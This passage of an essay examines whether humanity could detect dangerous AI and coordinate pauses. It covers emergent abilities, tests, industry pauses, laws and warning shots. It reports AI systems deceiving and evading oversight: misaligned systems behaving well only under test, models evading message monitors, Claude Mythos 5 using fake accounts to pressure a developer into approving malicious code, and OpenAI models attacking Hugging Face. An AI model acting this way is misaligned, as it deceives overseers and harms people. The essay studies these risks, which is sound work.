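Cappelen and colleagues respond to this hope with their third difficulty. They expect progress in safety to be uneven, with periods in which danger grows faster than protection. For example, a monitor might catch harmful plans by reading the messages that AI systems send one another, until a new generation learns to communicate in ways the monitor can't interpret. People would then be exposed until somebody built a better monitor. If there were one such period each century, with a 5% chance of disaster in each, the total risk over 3,000 years would be about 79%, even if the years in between were perfectly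 safe. Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that developers would ever settle for a safe system, since its safety would encourage them to build a more powerful one.

These figures are pessimistic largely because they cover such a long time. Over one century, the same assumptions give a risk of 5%, and nobody knows whether dangerous periods would keep recurring for 3,000 years or stop after a few decades. Cappelen and colleagues say that their challenges could also apply over shorter timespans, but the result then depends much more on how dangerous each period is.

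## Would people see the danger and agree to stop in time?

People deciding whether to build a superintelligence do not yet face an opponent able to outwit them. But Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system before building it, or that everyone able to build one would cooperate in holding back. The two problems make each other worse. People who can't tell exactly where the danger begins can still stay safe by stopping early, but they then give up more benefits on weaker evidence, which makes it harder to get everyone to agree.

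### Recognising a dangerous system

AI models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict, and Swoboda and colleagues cite two papers from 2022 on this. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a language model's overall error falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills can appear abruptly. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 got about 8% of three-digit additions right with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 80% with 175 billion. Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

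Other researchers soon disputed this. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford argued that much of the abruptness came from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time will pass about 0.1% of the tests. At 80% per step it will pass 11%, and at 95% it will pass 60%. The skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When they gave partial credit, the jumps they examined mostly turned into smooth curves.

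In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their training error falls below a certain point, even with smoother scoring. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would acquire the skill without that training. Their method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. The claim that emergent abilities are hard to predict is therefore still partly right, but developers can foresee more than the 2022 papers suggested.

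However, partial credit helps only if somebody is measuring the right steps. Real harm also often requires every step to succeed. For example, an AI system that gets nine-tenths of the way to escaping its developer's control has not escaped. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still lists sudden changes in capability with scale among the limitations of its assessment.

Swoboda et al. also point out that developers understand little about how their models work inside, and that tools for explaining this can produce "interpretability illusions", plausible but misleading explanations. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google described an early example in 2021. In one collection of text, the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to share a theme, but sentences from another collection suggested a different theme for the same neuron.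 Such an explanation could reassure a developer looking for signs of dangerous planning.

Their last reason is that scientific progress is uneven, so a breakthrough could greatly improve AI before experts agreed on what it meant. A sceptic can reply that developers don't have to predict a model's abilities if they can test the finished model before using it.

### A system that behaves well under test

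Testing works less well if the model can tell it is being tested. A misaligned AI system that understands its situation has a reason to behave well until it is free to act, because developers would retrain it or shut it down if it showed its real goals. People would then see good behaviour from both safe and dangerous systems.

In an invented example, a new system has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and a test catches 80% of misaligned systems and never fails a safe one. If the system passes, the chance of misalignment falls to about 2%. But if misaligned systems recognise the test so well that it catches only 10% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%.

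Gradual progress would not solve this problem. If each generation of AI systems were slightly better than the last at telling a test from real use, test results could improve from year to year while becoming less informative. Developers might then draw unwarranted confidence from a long record of successful tests.

Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute faced a real case of this difficulty in 2026. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts during one of the institute's evaluations to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The reason could be improved training, or that those models detected that they were being evaluated.

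This case partly supports the sceptics, since the testers did catch Mythos 5. A model can also notice that a situation looks artificial without having hidden hostile goals. But until the experts settle which explanation is right, they can't say how far to trust the newer models' good behaviour.

Outside reviewers had similar doubts about Anthropic's August risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were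 not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. Their finding matters for the Checkpoints argument because limited capabilities stop being a reason for reassurance as models improve. People would then need tests that detect the danger, and the reviewers were unsure about those tests.

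In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with access to much more of Anthropic's non-public data than it had for the first. The review covers the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So even when a threshold is set in advance, people may not know whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. Whether an update makes the threshold stricter or looser, the company that sets it is also the one that would have to stop.

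### Agreeing to stop

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Swoboda et al. observe that no leading laboratory joined. Developers went on to build more powerful models, which could handle images and use the internet. Swoboda et al. argue that if companies can't agree to pause while the economic benefits of AI are still limited, there is no good reason to expect them to act responsibly when the stakes are highest.

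Higher stakes would increase the temptation to continue, but they could also make the danger more obvious. A company that refused to pause in 2023 may have thought the models of that time were harmless. In that case, its refusal is weak evidence of what it would do if it were frightened.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives roughly this explanation for changing his position. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because there was little to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". By September 2026 he wanted companies to slow down, because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face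 in July.

His account is also convenient for him, since Anthropic became one of the leading companies during the years when he thought a pause made no sense. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that by September Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Still, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, whereas no leading laboratory joined the pause in 2023.

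People inside the companies share Swoboda and colleagues' worry about competition. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They said the world still lacks the tools to slow AI development across the whole frontier, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

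Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing no matter what its rivals do, even though all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. An agreement then holds only if somebody punishes those who break it. But the companies may be in a more hopeful position, which game theorists call an assurance game. In that case, each company would rather stop if it could be sure that the others were stopping too, so reliable monitoring might be enough to sustain an agreement.

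Which description fits depends on what the companies want, and their public statements are weak evidence of that. Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and had a credible way to show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. A company in an assurance game would say this. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not consider the statement a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

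### One company's pause and a collective halt

Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, Axios reported that month. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. So a frontier developer can notice a problem and stop for a while, even in the middle of a race. But OpenAI decided by itself when to stop and when to resume, and its rivals had no obligation to pause.

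Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that such temporary changes were a good first step. He wanted all the leading companies to slow down in a way that outsiders could predict and verify, and he thought companies still had to use the time gained to set up serious preventive controls.

Anthropic delayed training its next model without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, giving it at least six more weeks to improve security and alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Amodei explained that six weeks is a lot in a race where American companies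 are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The delay looks much smaller when measured by its effect on AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly. On these figures, each week of delayed pretraining postpones those capabilities by less than half a day, largely because Anthropic's other research continues.

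Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training each new frontier model it would not use that model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that this wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei would like to see in law would delay it by about four months. The delays would be short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei himself had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model too, so the two sets of estimates do not confirm each other, and nobody has been able to check that model against a real takeoff in AI research.

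In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the details, Häggström (2026) changed the lower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

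Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks one or two extra years would help greatly. If he is right, countries with a lead might gain much of what they need without a worldwide halt. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so even a pause by every American company would not last long enough, and an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.

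The events of 2026 weaken Swoboda and colleagues' inference from the 2023 letter in one respect. Companies that would not pause in 2023 have since shown that they will accept short, costly delays. But no group of rival companies has stopped together, as the first checkpoint requires, and a superintelligence built by the one company that continues would be as dangerous as any other.

Governments could bind all the companies under their authority at once, but the main American state laws don't stop anyone from building superintelligence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report such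 incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to a November 2026 article in the trade publication The Paypers. These laws may help people recognise danger, because they make companies disclose incidents they might prefer to hide.

Amodei has proposed going further by letting the government block the training or use of models that present an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this but expects judgements about risk to be contested because the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped. Officials with this power would still have to recognise when to use it.

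### Warning shots

An accident could convince people that the danger is real and give them something obvious to agree on, such as banning the particular capability that caused it. Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways in which humanity might come to ban research on more powerful AI: accidents might frighten people into it, AI systems might persuade them to stop, or people might conclude after long public debate that the research is too dangerous.

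Whether an accident would lead to a ban depends partly on its size. A tiny accident would convince few people, while one that killed half of humanity would surely convince the survivors, but larger accidents are also less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a small accident has a 90% chance of happening and a 1% chance of producing a ban if it does, for a combined chance of 0.9%. A medium one with chances of 20% and 30% would give 6%, and a huge one with chances of 2% and 90% would give 1.8%. With these figures, most of the chance of a ban comes from medium accidents.

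The accident also has to be clearly the fault of an AI system, and that system must be hard to fix. Otherwise, people are tempted to blame human error, or to correct the one feature that went wrong and carry on. Cappelen et al. think a near-accident might be enough, or even a faked one.

They find encouraging precedents in the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and in nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island, which made it harder to build reactors. Neither led to a lasting ban, and two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began operating in 2023 and 2024. Cappelen and colleagues also give counterexamples. Air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet societies have banned neither cars nor the devices that pollute the air.

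The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face met only some of their conditions. AI systems plainly carried it out, but Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He adds that it is easy to dismiss as the failure of one company, although similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. OpenAI could also respond by improving its containment. The breach led to a pause in training and helped change Amodei's mind about pacing, so it served as a warning to some of the people in charge, but it didn't produce a ban.

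Cappelen and colleagues consider the idea that accidents might save humanity by leading to a ban on AI development, and conclude that preventing accidents can make a ban less likely. They imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They recommend more work on "accident leveraging", which means raising the chance that an accident or near-accident leads to a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let every accident happen. They add that people who take this argument seriously may have reason to prefer making companies liable after an accident over requiring a licence beforehand.

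In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, two philosophers connected with the University of Oslo, doubt that it is permissible to greatly increase the chance of serious harm to win support for a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. This is a strong objection to weakening safety rules so that accidents happen. But leveraging also includes preparing a political response to accidents that happen despite everyone's efforts, and the objection is much weaker against that.

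Swoboda et al. raise practical objections to relying on either small or nearly existential accidents as warnings. If an AI system killed a small number of people, those who profit from it could call the deaths a fixable technical glitch. After a nearly existential accident, it might be too late to regain control. A useful warning shot would have to fall between the two. It might also never come, because a misaligned system could behave well until it was powerful enough to take control. A plan that relies on accidents would then fail for the same reason as one that relies on tests.

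Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on anger about lost jobs. They argue that mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch, and that labour movements could press governments around the world for a ban. This would work best if automation came quickly, because gradual job losses would give governments time to calm people with small concessions. The slow change that other sceptics find reassuring would therefore not help their plan, which also requires societies to move some way towards the automated economy that Richards and colleagues treat as a checkpoint. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that AI could become dangerous before enough people lost their jobs, but they argue that widespread automation will probably come first because investors will pay for more capable models only if earlier ones make money. That is less convincing if companies can use their best models to speed up their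 own research before selling them.
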